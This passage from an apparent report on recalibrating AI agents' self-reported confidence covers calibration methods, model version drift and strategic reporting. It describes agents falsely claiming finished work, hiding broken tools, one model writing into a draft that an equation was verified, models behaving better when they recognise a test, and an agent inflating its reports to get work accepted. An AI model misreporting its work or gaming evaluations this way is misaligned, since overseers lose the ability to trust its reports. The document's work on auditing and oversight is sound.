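MARGIN beat all five rivals on the two moves to BigCodeBench and four of them on the move to business questions. On the stricter tests, no difference between MARGIN and a rival was statistically clear.

Most of MARGIN's lead over the recent success rate seems to come from discounting old outcomes faster. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so halfway through BigCodeBench a 200-answer window still contains almost twice as many outcomes from HumanEval as from BigCodeBench. When Armstrong slowed MARGIN's updates to give it a memory of about 200 reports, its ECE after the switch to BigCodeBench rose from 13 to 47, slightly worse than that of the recent success rate. Doubling the original update speed lowered the ECE to 10 but raised it on the stricter tests, where the work had changed less. The best memory length therefore depends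 on how suddenly the work changes, which an overseer seldom knows in advance.

The ranking changed when every method started from nothing. On BigCodeBench, four of the five rivals then had a lower ECE than MARGIN, by 3.8 to 9.0 points. One of them, the recent success rate, was 8.8 points lower, so an overseer would have done better to ignore the models' stated confidence and count their successes.

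Armstrong did not isolate the cause, but MARGIN's starting values probably contribute. They treat a new model as calibrated, which in the top band means an accuracy of 83%. If the model is actually right 20% of the time, the accuracy average will still be around 43% after 25 outcomes and 28% after 50. A plain count of successes has no such starting value.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme for routing work among models of different sizes. The scheme starts with one generic conversion for all models and gradually shifts to statistics for each model as observations accumulate. Those statistics describe how confident the model has recently been, not how often it was right, so they put the models on a common scale but don't correct a model that is always too confident.

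### When only the chosen model gets checked

In all these tests, MARGIN received the outcome of every model's answer to every task. An overseer who gives each task to one agent sees only that agent's outcome. Armstrong simulated this by giving MARGIN every model's outcome for the first set of tasks, but only the outcome of the model with the highest corrected confidence for each task in the second set.

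The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 13.0 to 46.5 after the move from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, and from 11.9 to 41.8 after the move from MBPP to BigCodeBench. It rose by about 6 points on the moves to business questions and competition maths. The five rivals had larger errors on BigCodeBench under the same restriction.

When the work suddenly gets harder, all nine models still have generous factors from the easy tasks. After the top model fails a few times, it drops down the ranking and is replaced by another model that still has its old factor. If the 144 tasks were spread evenly, each model would get 16 updates, after which 52% of the old average would remain.

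The ECE in this test covers the reports of all nine models, including reports that nobody would have acted on. It may therefore overstate the problem for an overseer who reads only the chosen model's reports. But the rule always picks the model with the highest corrected confidence, and that will often be one whose factor is out of date. Armstrong suggests occasionally checking some answers from the other models, but did not test how many checks this would take.

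### Agreement between agents

Correcting each model separately leaves open how much their agreement should count. Elahi and colleagues combine two corrected reports in log odds. If both agents give the same answer:

combined log odds = w × (log odds of agent 1 + log odds of agent 2)

If they give different answers, the system takes the more confident one, and the formula subtracts instead:

combined log odds = w × (higher log odds − lower log odds)

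Setting w to 1 treats the agents' evidence as independent. A smaller w discounts it.

Suppose two agents investigate a crashed server and both blame a memory leak, each with a corrected confidence of 70%. If one agent studied the memory graphs and the other found the faulty code, their evidence is largely separate, and w = 1 gives a combined confidence of 84%. But if both read the same log line, the second agent has added no evidence and the combined confidence should stay at 70%, which w = 0.5 gives. Elahi and colleagues' median of 0.65 gives 75%.

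They estimated w from 30 pairs of small open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models in each pair answered questions, read each other's reasoning once and answered again. Two ways of measuring confidence and two ways of combining it gave 120 estimates of w, and 118 were below 1. Recalibrating each model's confidence separately beforehand had not prevented overconfidence in the combined number. Applying the discount lowered the ECE from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence, and from 0.100 to 0.055 for confidence based on the probabilities that the models gave to their own words.

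The discount hardly changed how the answers ranked. It also gives the overseer the same 75% whether two agents agree because of one log line or because of two separate findings, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

Another weakness of the formula for disagreement is that it assumes one of the two agents is right. If their corrected confidences are 70% and 60% and w is 1, it gives the first agent's answer a 61% chance of being right. That is correct for a yes-or-no question with independent evidence. On a question with many possible answers, both agents may be wrong. If only one answer is right and the agents err independently, the first agent's answer has a 48% chance of being right and the second's has a 31% chance, which leaves a 21% chance that both are wrong.

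Agreement among agents can also be stronger evidence than a simple vote count suggests. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of agents that chose the winning answer with how often that answer was right. When agents worked separately on school maths problems, the vote share understated accuracy because their mistakes tended to differ. An answer with 40% of the votes could be quite safe if the other 60% were scattered across different answers. When agents answered in a chain, each influenced by those before it, on questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the vote share overstated accuracy because they converged on the same mistakes.

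Huang and colleagues' method uses the same agents' answers when they can't communicate. It lowers the confidence in an agreement that seems to come from communication, and can raise it where the disagreement looks harmless. The method separated right from wrong answers better than the earlier methods they tested, with a competitive ECE, but it requires an extra run of every question. If the overseer only needs confidence to match accuracy on average, Platt scaling of the vote share achieves much of that correction. It lowered the average ECE from 0.18 to 0.08 and left the AUROC at 0.73.

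### Using the whole run

The record of a run contains much more information than the single number an agent states as its confidence. It includes the run's length, for example, which worked so well in Matsnev's tests on household chores. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) estimates the chance of success from the whole run, using a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration.

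As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word). The method summarises these probabilities over the whole run in 48 numbers. They cover the model's confidence in its first and last steps, how much that confidence varied within a step and changed from one step to the next, and the length of the run. A logistic regression turns the 48 numbers into an estimated chance that the run succeeded. The version in the table leaves out the numbers that add little to the estimate.

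| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The method improved AUROC by about 0.10 on SimpleQA and GPQA, which no discount factor applied to the stated confidence could have done. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell the most but AUROC rose only slightly. There, the method mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeds, much as Platt scaling did for the reviewers in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues.

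The comparison on that exam also favours the method, because the simple baseline was temperature scaling, which left an ECE of about 0.43. Temperature scaling can lower a 90% report towards 50% but never below it, and these agents were right far less than half the time. A correction with a shift could have lowered reports below 50%, but the baselines did not include one. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time, so the method's ECE of 0.031 is smaller than the error in the marking.

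Zhang and colleagues then trained the method on one set of questions and used it on another without retraining. A version trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, than one trained on HotpotQA itself, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082. On GPQA, the SimpleQA version did worse, with an ECE of 0.304 against 0.102 for a version trained on GPQA.

The most informative transfer was from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, to Humanity's Last Exam. The ECE was 0.504, sixteen times the figure for direct training, but the AUROC was 0.645, almost the same as the 0.644 from direct training. The method could still recognise bad runs, but the success rate it had learned did not apply to the new questions. An overseer who moves such a tool to new work may therefore need only enough checked outcomes to adjust its overall confidence to the new success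 rate.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven question sets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. Its ECE of 0.118 was better than the 0.142 from training on GAIA directly. But its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time, so the estimates were of little practical use. Training on GAIA directly gave a better Brier score (0.233) and a better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647). The method also needs token probabilities, which some developers don't provide.

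A developer with access to the model itself can train it to give better reports instead of correcting them afterwards. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent with 7 billion parameters state its confidence at every step, and scored each statement against the task's outcome with a proper scoring rule. Training on recorded runs raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. In a separate experiment, the agent learned while practising household chores. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. Whether this works for large models on long tasks is unknown.

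### Weights based on past losses

The overseer could also leave the individual reports alone and give each agent a weight according to its record. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose this for a program that coordinates several agents. The program first learns to translate each agent's messages into a probability that the task will succeed. It then scores these probabilities with the log loss:

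log loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

A prediction of 60% has a loss of 0.51 if the task succeeds and 0.92 if it fails. If L is an agent's total loss so far, its weight is proportional to e^(−βL), where β sets how strongly differences in loss affect the weights. Each agent's weight then controls how far its messages can move the program's estimate.

After 100 tasks, agent A's corrected reports of 60% have a total loss of 67.3, and agent B's reports of 70% have a total loss of 61.1. With β at 0.1, A gets 35% of the weight and B gets 65%. After 1,000 tasks at the same success rates, A's share is 0.2%. The difference in quality between the agents hasn't changed, but the difference between their total losses grows with the number of tasks, so the formula eventually gives A almost no weight.

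The proposal also penalises agents that the program consults more often, because it adds up each agent's losses across the tasks it was consulted on. If two agents are equally good and the program has consulted one twice as often, that agent has twice the loss and gets a much lower weight. Averaging the loss per task would fix this and stop the weights from drifting apart over time. But an average would still penalise an agent that gets harder tasks, unless the program compares agents on the same work.

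Papamarkou and colleagues did not run an experiment, and they present the scheme as a starting point. They recommend lower weights for sources that share a model, a prompt or a search tool, to account for agents that repeat one another.

### Forecasts that are too cautious

Corrections to agents' reports on their own work nearly always lower the agents' estimates, but the best-known correction for AI systems that forecast world events moves probabilities away from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten agents search the news separately and each make a forecast. A supervising agent looks into their disagreements and can revise the average. Finally, the system multiplies the log odds by √3, or about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67%, 85% into 95% and 20% into 8%.

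On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, the plain average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Multiplying the average's log odds by √3, a factor taken from Neyman and Roughgarden's work on extremizing rather than fitted to these results, improved the score to 0.1076. A factor learned from the other questions in the same set did about as well, at 0.1071. One learned from a different collection of questions reached only 0.1104, a little over half of that improvement.

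Alur and colleagues believe the caution arose because the models learned to hedge in training from human feedback. They give examples of models that avoided near-certain forecasts in case something unexpected happened. But the forecasts they corrected were averages, which tend to be too cautious anyway. Hedging by language models also can't explain why the median forecast of human superforecasters on the same questions improved most with a factor of 1.72.

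A follow-up from the same laboratory supports the view that averaging matters. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same push to GPT-5.1's forecasts on questions from May to July 2026, which worsened the Brier score by 1.7%. Averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%. The push may have failed because this time it was applied to single forecasts, although the model and the questions were also different.

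Other results show that single models can be overconfident. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Nel in which frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most did worse than they would have by stating the base rate. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that reasoning before answering yes or no often leads models to extreme probabilities. Its learned correction, which used human forecasts as well as outcomes, improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125.

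An overseer therefore has to learn which way to correct a report from other reports of the same kind. Multiplying the log odds by √3 would raise GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate for its finished patches from 73% to 85%, even though 73% is already about twice the true success rate.

Yuan and colleagues also found a way to improve forecasts by comparing them with each other. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so winning by at least 1% can't be less likely than winning by at least 5%. Forecasting systems often break such rules because they answer each question separately. The same check would catch a coding agent that gives its patch an 80% chance of passing all the tests but a 70% chance of passing the first half of them.

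For each question, Yuan and colleagues had a language model write several related questions. They then trained a second model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the forecasts jointly. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. More consistent forecasts were not always more accurate, since a model without the special training removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

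## Comparisons of model versions: how long a correction lasts

A correction is learned from one version of a model and the work it did in the past. It can become inaccurate if the overseer gives the agent new tasks, or if the developer releases a new version or alters the model without changing its name. Armstrong's tests of MARGIN covered only the first of these changes, because the models stayed the same.

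New versions arrive quickly. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, counts five releases of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Opus 4.8 came six weeks after Opus 4.7, according to thezvi's blog review *Claude Opus 4.8*.

### False claims of success from one release to the next

The best evidence of how long a correction lasts would come from applying the same measure of self-reports to successive versions of a model. OverclaimBench applied one measure to twelve models, but no two of them were successive versions of the same model. The nearest substitute is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model, usually comparing it with its predecessor.

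In its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI measured deception, meaning messages that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. One test gave agents coding tasks they couldn't complete, for example because they had no network access. Others disabled the browsing tool or left out an image that the question was about. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, *GPT-5.6 System Card* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (all 2026) contain related measures. The table gives the main comparisons.

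| Card | What OpenAI measured | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Deception on impossible coding tasks | o3: 47% | GPT-5: 17% |
| GPT-5 | Deception with a broken browsing tool | o3: 61% | GPT-5: 11% |
| GPT-5 | Deception about a missing image | o3: 87% | GPT-5: 9% |
| GPT-5 | Responses flagged as deceptive in ordinary use | o3: 4.8% | GPT-5: 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | Misrepresenting finished work in ChatGPT | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol: about 30% lower |
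| GPT-6 Astra | Misleading final reports on coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra: about a quarter as many |
| GPT-6 Astra, updated test | Not admitting that the search tool was missing | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% | Astra: 1.6% |

A single release can substantially change the right discount factor. Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks and reports all of those as finished. If it also reports 47% of its failures as finished, 68% of its "finished" reports are true. If the next release reports only 17% of its failures as finished, that share rises to 85%. An overseer who kept the old factor of 0.68 would then trust the agent too little, even if the agent were no better at the work.

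The improvement was probably smaller in ordinary use than in these tests. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, so the tests resembled its training. Deception fell by 64% to 90% in the three tests, but flagged responses in ordinary conversations fell by only 56%. False alarms may explain part of the difference. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of honest responses from both models, the true fall would have been about 71%.

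The same pattern appears a year later. Astra made a quarter as many misleading reports as GPT-5.6 Sol in a coding test that OpenAI designed to provoke dishonesty. OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. Minor flags, most often for things like overstated confidence or success, fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, a drop of 30%. The flags cover other misbehaviour too, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But an overseer who cut her discount by three quarters because of the coding test would probably have cut it too much.

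A new version can also improve in one setting and get worse in another. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented finished work less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI found more serious misbehaviour from it in coding. In one case, the model changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it had information showing this was false.

### Why the figures can't be joined into a trend

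The cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and Astra are hard to read as one series. GPT-5 deceived users 11% of the time when its browsing tool was broken, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released eleven months later, failed to mention a missing search tool 77.8% of the time. Models may have become much less honest about broken tools in between, or the later test may be harder.

OpenAI changed its methods several times over this period. For GPT-5, it monitored a sample of conversations from each model. For GPT-5.4, it took past GPT-5.2 conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and added two kinds of deception to the list. By GPT-5.6, it had changed this replay procedure so much that it could not fairly compare the results with its earlier forecasts. The scores for older models also come from recent snapshots, which may differ from the versions OpenAI first released.

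A small change in a test can greatly change a comparison between models. Astra's card first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra when the search tool was missing. After OpenAI slightly updated the test, the ratio was about 49. Such a ratio varies widely when the smaller rate is close to zero, so the two percentages are more useful.

The clearest example of a method effect is GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of serious misbehaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a rate of 0.251% of coding tasks from the July card. In September, OpenAI reported 0.135% for the same model, using different tasks and tracking 11 categories instead of 6. Astra's rate on those tasks was 0.063%, which was 53% lower than Sol's. Comparing Astra with Sol's July figure would have given a fall of 75%. An overseer should therefore compare two versions only within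 one card, where both faced the same test.

Anthropic's tests have changed as well. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 often guessed what code did from the names used in it instead of tracing it, so Anthropic built a test with misleading names. Opus 4.8 was the first model to get a perfect score. The test measures unsupported claims about code, not false reports of finished work, so it can't show how much to discount a model's claim that it has completed a task.

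### Indirect evidence from other tasks

Research on how versions differ in other judgements gives a better idea of how large the changes are, although none of it measures agents' reports on their own work. In Guo's set of comparisons, the largest, twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and rated each from 1 to 4. Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as a vote to accept.

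On a main sample of 24 papers, less a few that some models recognised, the share of votes to accept changed as follows:

| Reviewer | Share of votes to accept |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

The fall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 was 52 points on 183 randomly chosen papers. Two Gemini versions differed by 53 points on 60 papers. Chance variation between runs can't explain this, since rerunning either Opus version on the main sample moved only one paper across the threshold.

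Suppose a conference corrected for Opus 4.6's leniency by multiplying its acceptance rate by 0.38, which brings 82% down to the human rate of 31%. Applying the same factor to Opus 5.5 would lower its acceptance rate from 12% to less than 5%. Opus 5.5 was already too strict, so the old correction would have made its error worse.

Guo told the models in the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted, but Opus 4.6 voted to accept 92% and Opus 5.5 only 12%. Part of the change between versions was in the written reviews. When Guo removed the scores and had each version rate the other's criticisms, the newer version's criticisms alone lowered the acceptance share by 35 points. An overseer who corrects only the final number would miss a change like that in the text of a report.

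The ranking of papers changed much less than the acceptance rate. Opus 4.6 and 5.5 also estimated each paper's standing among all submissions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. The whole-run method of Zhang, Xiong and Wu also kept its ranking but not its level on new questions. After an update, an overseer might therefore keep the shape of her old correction and first relearn its level, using a single shift in log odds.

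The ranking doesn't always stay the same from one version to the next, though. The two Gemini versions Guo compared had a correlation of 0.44 on the main sample and 0.77 on a larger one. Two versions of GPT Luna had a correlation of only 0.10.

Newer versions aren't always better. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them fill in another as that person. They then checked whether the simulated answers to the two questionnaires were related the way people's answers are. The newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures.

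An average can also hide changes on individual tasks. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted the answers that small open-weight models got right before an update and wrong after it. On HumanEval, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems in the usable sample, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. No single warning sign predicted the losses across all tasks and updates. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, it more often helped to compare the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text. That comparison needs access to the models' internals, which the developers of most leading models don't give.

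### Changes behind an unchanged name

Developers can update the model behind a general name such as "GPT-4" without announcing a new version, so an overseer may not know that the model has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to this problem in 2023, when they compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. In an early form of their best-known test, every number was prime, and GPT-4 went from recognising nearly all of them as prime to recognising almost none. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the model had never been good at telling primes from other numbers and had mostly switched its default answer from "prime" to "not prime".

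*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a more recent case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Silent updates are hard to prove from outside, as a small study shows. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o judge an agent's answers and let the agent adopt the styles that won. Liu measured how far habits learned on one kind of task carried over to another, counting anything above 0.5 as strong. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.18. Eight runs in June, through the same reseller and with the same dated model name, all gave exactly 0. Liu concluded that only a silent update could plausibly explain the change.

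Later evidence in the same study weakens that conclusion. When Liu repeated the test on 27 June through another provider, the effect returned, at between 0.95 and 1.25. A lasting change by OpenAI should have appeared there too. The first reseller may have passed the requests to a different model, and eight results of exactly zero would also fit a fault that stopped the agent from learning. Whatever the cause, the numbers an overseer relies on have changed, but she should repeat the test through another provider before she blames the developer.

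She also has to know how much an unchanged model varies. Kaplan recommends testing the same model twice to see how large a difference arises by chance, and stating how large a change the test could have missed. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's work, the same version gave a different answer the second time in 2.8% or 7.0% of cases. If 7 of 100 test results flip at random, the total will often move by up to 5 points even though the model hasn't changed.

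### What relearning costs

MARGIN's running average gives each new outcome a weight of 0.04. After a sudden change, the part of the old error that remains is:

remaining error after n outcomes = 0.96ⁿ × original error

Suppose a new version of an agent still states a 90% chance of success but succeeds on 60% of its tasks, down from 80%. The right discount factor falls from 0.89 to 0.67, so the overseer's old factor is too high by 0.22. Half of that error is left after 17 outcomes, when the overseer's factor will be around 0.78, and a tenth is left after about 57, when it will be around 0.69.

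A running average that discounts old outcomes this quickly also stays noisy, however many outcomes it includes. An overseer who knows the date of the update can instead discard the old record and start a new count. In this example, the running average is more accurate until the 17th outcome after the update, when both methods are typically off by about 12 points. After that, the new count is more accurate.

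For a fresh count, the number of audited tasks needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ (margin of error)²

With a success rate p of 60%, that gives:

| Margin of error (95%) | Audited tasks | Working days at five audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 92 | 19 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 74 |
| ±3 points | 1,024 | 205 |

An overseer who did five audits a day for six weeks, or 30 working days, would know the agent's success rate to within about 8 percentage points when its successor arrived. To get within 5 points, she would need more than twelve audits a day, and those would cover only one kind of task, one prompt and one moment in the work.

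Does the old record save her any of this? It depends on how much versions usually differ. If the success rate typically changes by s from one version to the next (as a standard deviation), even a perfect record of the old version is worth only this many outcomes from the new one:

n = p(1 − p) ÷ s²

At a 60% success rate, the old record is as informative as 96 fresh outcomes if versions typically differ by 5 percentage points, 24 if they differ by 10, and 6 if they differ by 20. Between successive Opus versions in Guo's main sample, the acceptance share typically moved by 26 points. If agents' success rates or reports moved as much, a year of careful records would be less informative than four new audits. Peer review may well be an extreme case, but because the old record's value depends so heavily on how much versions differ, an overseer shouldn't give it much weight until she has seen a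 few updates.

### How weather services dealt with new models

Weather services have had this problem for about fifty years. A computer model of the atmosphere makes regular local errors, partly because its grid is too coarse to represent every hill and valley. *The Use of Model Output Statistics (MOS) in Objective Weather Forecasting* (Glahn and Lowry, 1972) described how to correct these errors by comparing the model's past forecasts for a place with the weather that followed, then fitting an equation that predicts the weather from the forecast. Recalibrating an agent's reports uses the same method to predict success instead of temperature or rainfall.

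The equations fit one version of the model. Suppose that version forecasts temperatures in a valley 3 degrees too high, and the correction subtracts 3. If an improved version is only 1 degree too high, the old correction makes its forecast 2 degrees too low, and users would do better with no correction. The same can happen with an agent. Suppose the overseer multiplies the agent's stated confidence by 0.67. If a better version states 70% and succeeds 65% of the time, she will read its 70% as 47%.

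Waiting for a new weather model to build up its own record takes years for rare events such as heavy rain. Canada's service gradually shifted the weight from the old model's cases to the new one's, much as MARGIN does. Hamill, Whitaker and Wei (2004), in *Ensemble Reforecasting*, instead ran a fixed 1998 version of the main US medium-range model on more than twenty years of past weather. These runs, called reforecasts, immediately gave them a long history of errors for that exact version, because the actual weather was already on record.

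In a test over 100 winter days, the corrected forecasts for the second week were more skilful than the official forecasts for days six to ten, although the model was several years old. Ten years of past cases gave most of the benefit, and reforecasting one day in five was nearly enough, because errors on neighbouring days are similar. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now routinely runs reforecasts for the previous twenty years, so it updates its corrections as its model changes.

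### Rerunning a fixed set of tasks

The counterpart for agents is a fixed set of tasks that the overseer can score. Every new version works through the set before she relies on its reports. She records the version's stated confidence and the outcome for each task, then fits the new correction to those records. If automatic tests score the tasks, 369 of them may take hours instead of 74 working days.

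Running both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 70, gaining 15 that the old one failed and losing 5 that it solved. The standard error of the 10-point difference is 4.4 points. If each version had run on a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error would have been 6.7 points, and each version would have needed about 240 tasks to reach the same precision.

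The fixed set helps distinguish the three kinds of change. If the agent's reports become less reliable in daily work but its results on the fixed set stay the same, the tasks have probably changed. If the results on the fixed set change while the model's name stays the same, she should suspect a silent change. To detect one, she has to rerun the set regularly, not only after announcements, and Liu suggests doing so once a month.

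Forecasters can score any new weather model against the same past weather, but a new version of an agent does the work differently, so the overseer has to score its work again. OpenAI's replays of past conversations come closest to reforecasts, and they rely on another model to judge the new replies. For ChatGPT, the replay's estimates of GPT-5.5's rates of misaligned behaviour were off by a factor of 1.5 in the median category. Comparing two replays removes errors that affect both equally, and Kaplan makes the same argument for AI judges in general. The comparison works only if the same judge scores both versions of the agent.

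**Leakage.** A fixed set loses its value if its tasks or their answers get into the model's training data, or if the agent can find them online. If an agent succeeds on 90% of leaked tasks and reports 90%, its discount factor will be 1, even if it succeeds on only 60% of new work. Guo found signs of this with papers whose fate was already public. Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept all 11 that it said it recognised, when about 5 would have been expected. After Anthropic removed leaks from 11 problems in a web-research test of the same model, 8 of its answers were still correct.

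A model may also notice that it is being tested and report more honestly than usual. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation group Apollo Research found a rate of 50.6% in its tests of Astra at the highest reasoning setting, and considered the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests weak evidence either way. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra could be faking its good results.

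When OpenAI left out every case in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This only partly answers whether test recognition explains the difference, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. OpenAI also found that Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. If a model recognised half of the tests and never misreported in those, its misreporting rate in real work would be twice the measured rate. If it recognised nine tests in ten, the real rate would be ten times the measured rate.

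An overseer should run the test set with the settings she uses in daily work, because settings can change how a model behaves. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Astra's failure rate with the missing search tool was 1.6% at the maximum reasoning setting but 3.3% with a simulated time limit of four hours. OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard instructions that its products include to discourage deception.

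Once a model gets a perfect score on a test, as Opus 4.8 did on Anthropic's test with misleading names, the test is too easy to measure further improvement. A perfect score also doesn't prove that the fault is gone. If an agent makes no false reports in 100 tasks, its true rate of false reports could still be as high as 3%.

Some of these problems require new tasks, but new tasks break the comparison with earlier versions. At each update, the overseer can replace part of the set, say a quarter, and run the new tasks on the outgoing version too, while the developer still offers it, so that both versions have attempted every task in the set. She should take the new tasks from her own recent work, keep them private, and check the resulting correction against a few random audits of live work, where there is no test for the agent to recognise.

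## Theory of reporters who know they will be discounted

A discount factor stays correct only if the agent's reports don't change in response to it. Suppose an agent wants its work accepted, knows how likely each finished task is to be right, and can find out how the overseer corrects its reports. Half of its tasks have a 60% chance of being right and half have a 50% chance. At first it multiplies both by 1.5 and reports 90% and 75%. The overseer audits some of the work, learns a discount factor of two-thirds, and recovers the true chances exactly. She accepts any task with a corrected confidence of at least 60%, so she gets the better half of the tasks.

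The agent then works out that a report of 90% is enough, and reports 90% on the worse half too. The overseer's next audits show that work reported at 90% is right 55% of the time, so she lowers the factor to 0.61. A report now has to be at least just over 98% to pass, so the agent raises its reports again.

| Stage | Report on 60% tasks | Report on 50% tasks | Refitted factor | Report needed to pass |
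|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent adapts | 90% | 75% | 0.67 | 90% |
| First adaptation | 90% | 90% | 0.61 | 98% |
| Second adaptation | 98% | 98% | 0.56 | 107% |
| Third adaptation | 100% | 100% | 0.55 | 109% |

By the end, every report is 100% and every corrected report is 55%, the agent's base rate. The corrected numbers are perfectly calibrated, but the overseer can no longer tell the two kinds of task apart, so she refuses everything, including the 60% tasks she wants. With a base rate above 60%, she would accept everything, including the 50% tasks.

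The reports became useless because the agent lost nothing by exaggerating and was trying to get all of its work accepted, however bad. Economists have worked out what happens when either condition is relaxed.

### An agent that wants only a little more than the truth

Cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies how much it can convey when the two sides want somewhat different things. In the usual example, restated in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008), the truth is a number equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which here can stand for an agent's chance of success. The overseer wants her estimate to match the truth, while the agent wants it to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of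 the distance between her estimate and the estimate that side wants.

With a bias of 0.1, an agent with a 50% chance of success wants the overseer to believe 60%. If she took exact numbers at face value, it would say 60%, and if she subtracted 10 points, it would say 70%. Exact reports are unstable because the agent would inflate them to offset any such correction, but coarse reports can be stable. Suppose the agent says only "low" or "high", and the overseer takes these to mean below and above 30%. Her best estimates are then 15% and 65%. An agent at exactly 30% wants her to believe 40%, which is equally far from both estimates, so it is indifferent between the messages. An agent below 30% prefers "low" because 15% is closer than 65% to what it wants her to believe, and an agent above 30% prefers "high" because 65% is closer. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by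 changing its behaviour alone.

In this example, each interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With b at 0.1, three intervals would need widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1, so at most two messages are possible. A bias of 0.02 allows five. At a bias of 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, so the agent's report carries no information. The average Brier score across these tasks would be 0.167 with honest exact reports, 0.197 with the two messages possible at a bias of 0.1, and 0.25 with no information.

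The agent loses from this too. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel showed that before the sender learns the truth, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. But once the agent knows its chance of success on a particular task, it has an incentive to exaggerate.

Repeated refitting can settle on the informative equilibrium. Suppose the overseer starts by taking "high" to mean above 50%, so she estimates 25% when the agent says "low" and 75% when it says "high". The agent, with its bias of 0.1, then says "high" whenever its chance is above 40%. As she refits and the agent responds, the boundary moves to 35%, then 32.5%, and so on towards 30%. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, found that under some conditions exactly one equilibrium is stable against this back-and-forth. If the sender's bias is upward at the top of the scale, that equilibrium has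 the largest possible number of messages.

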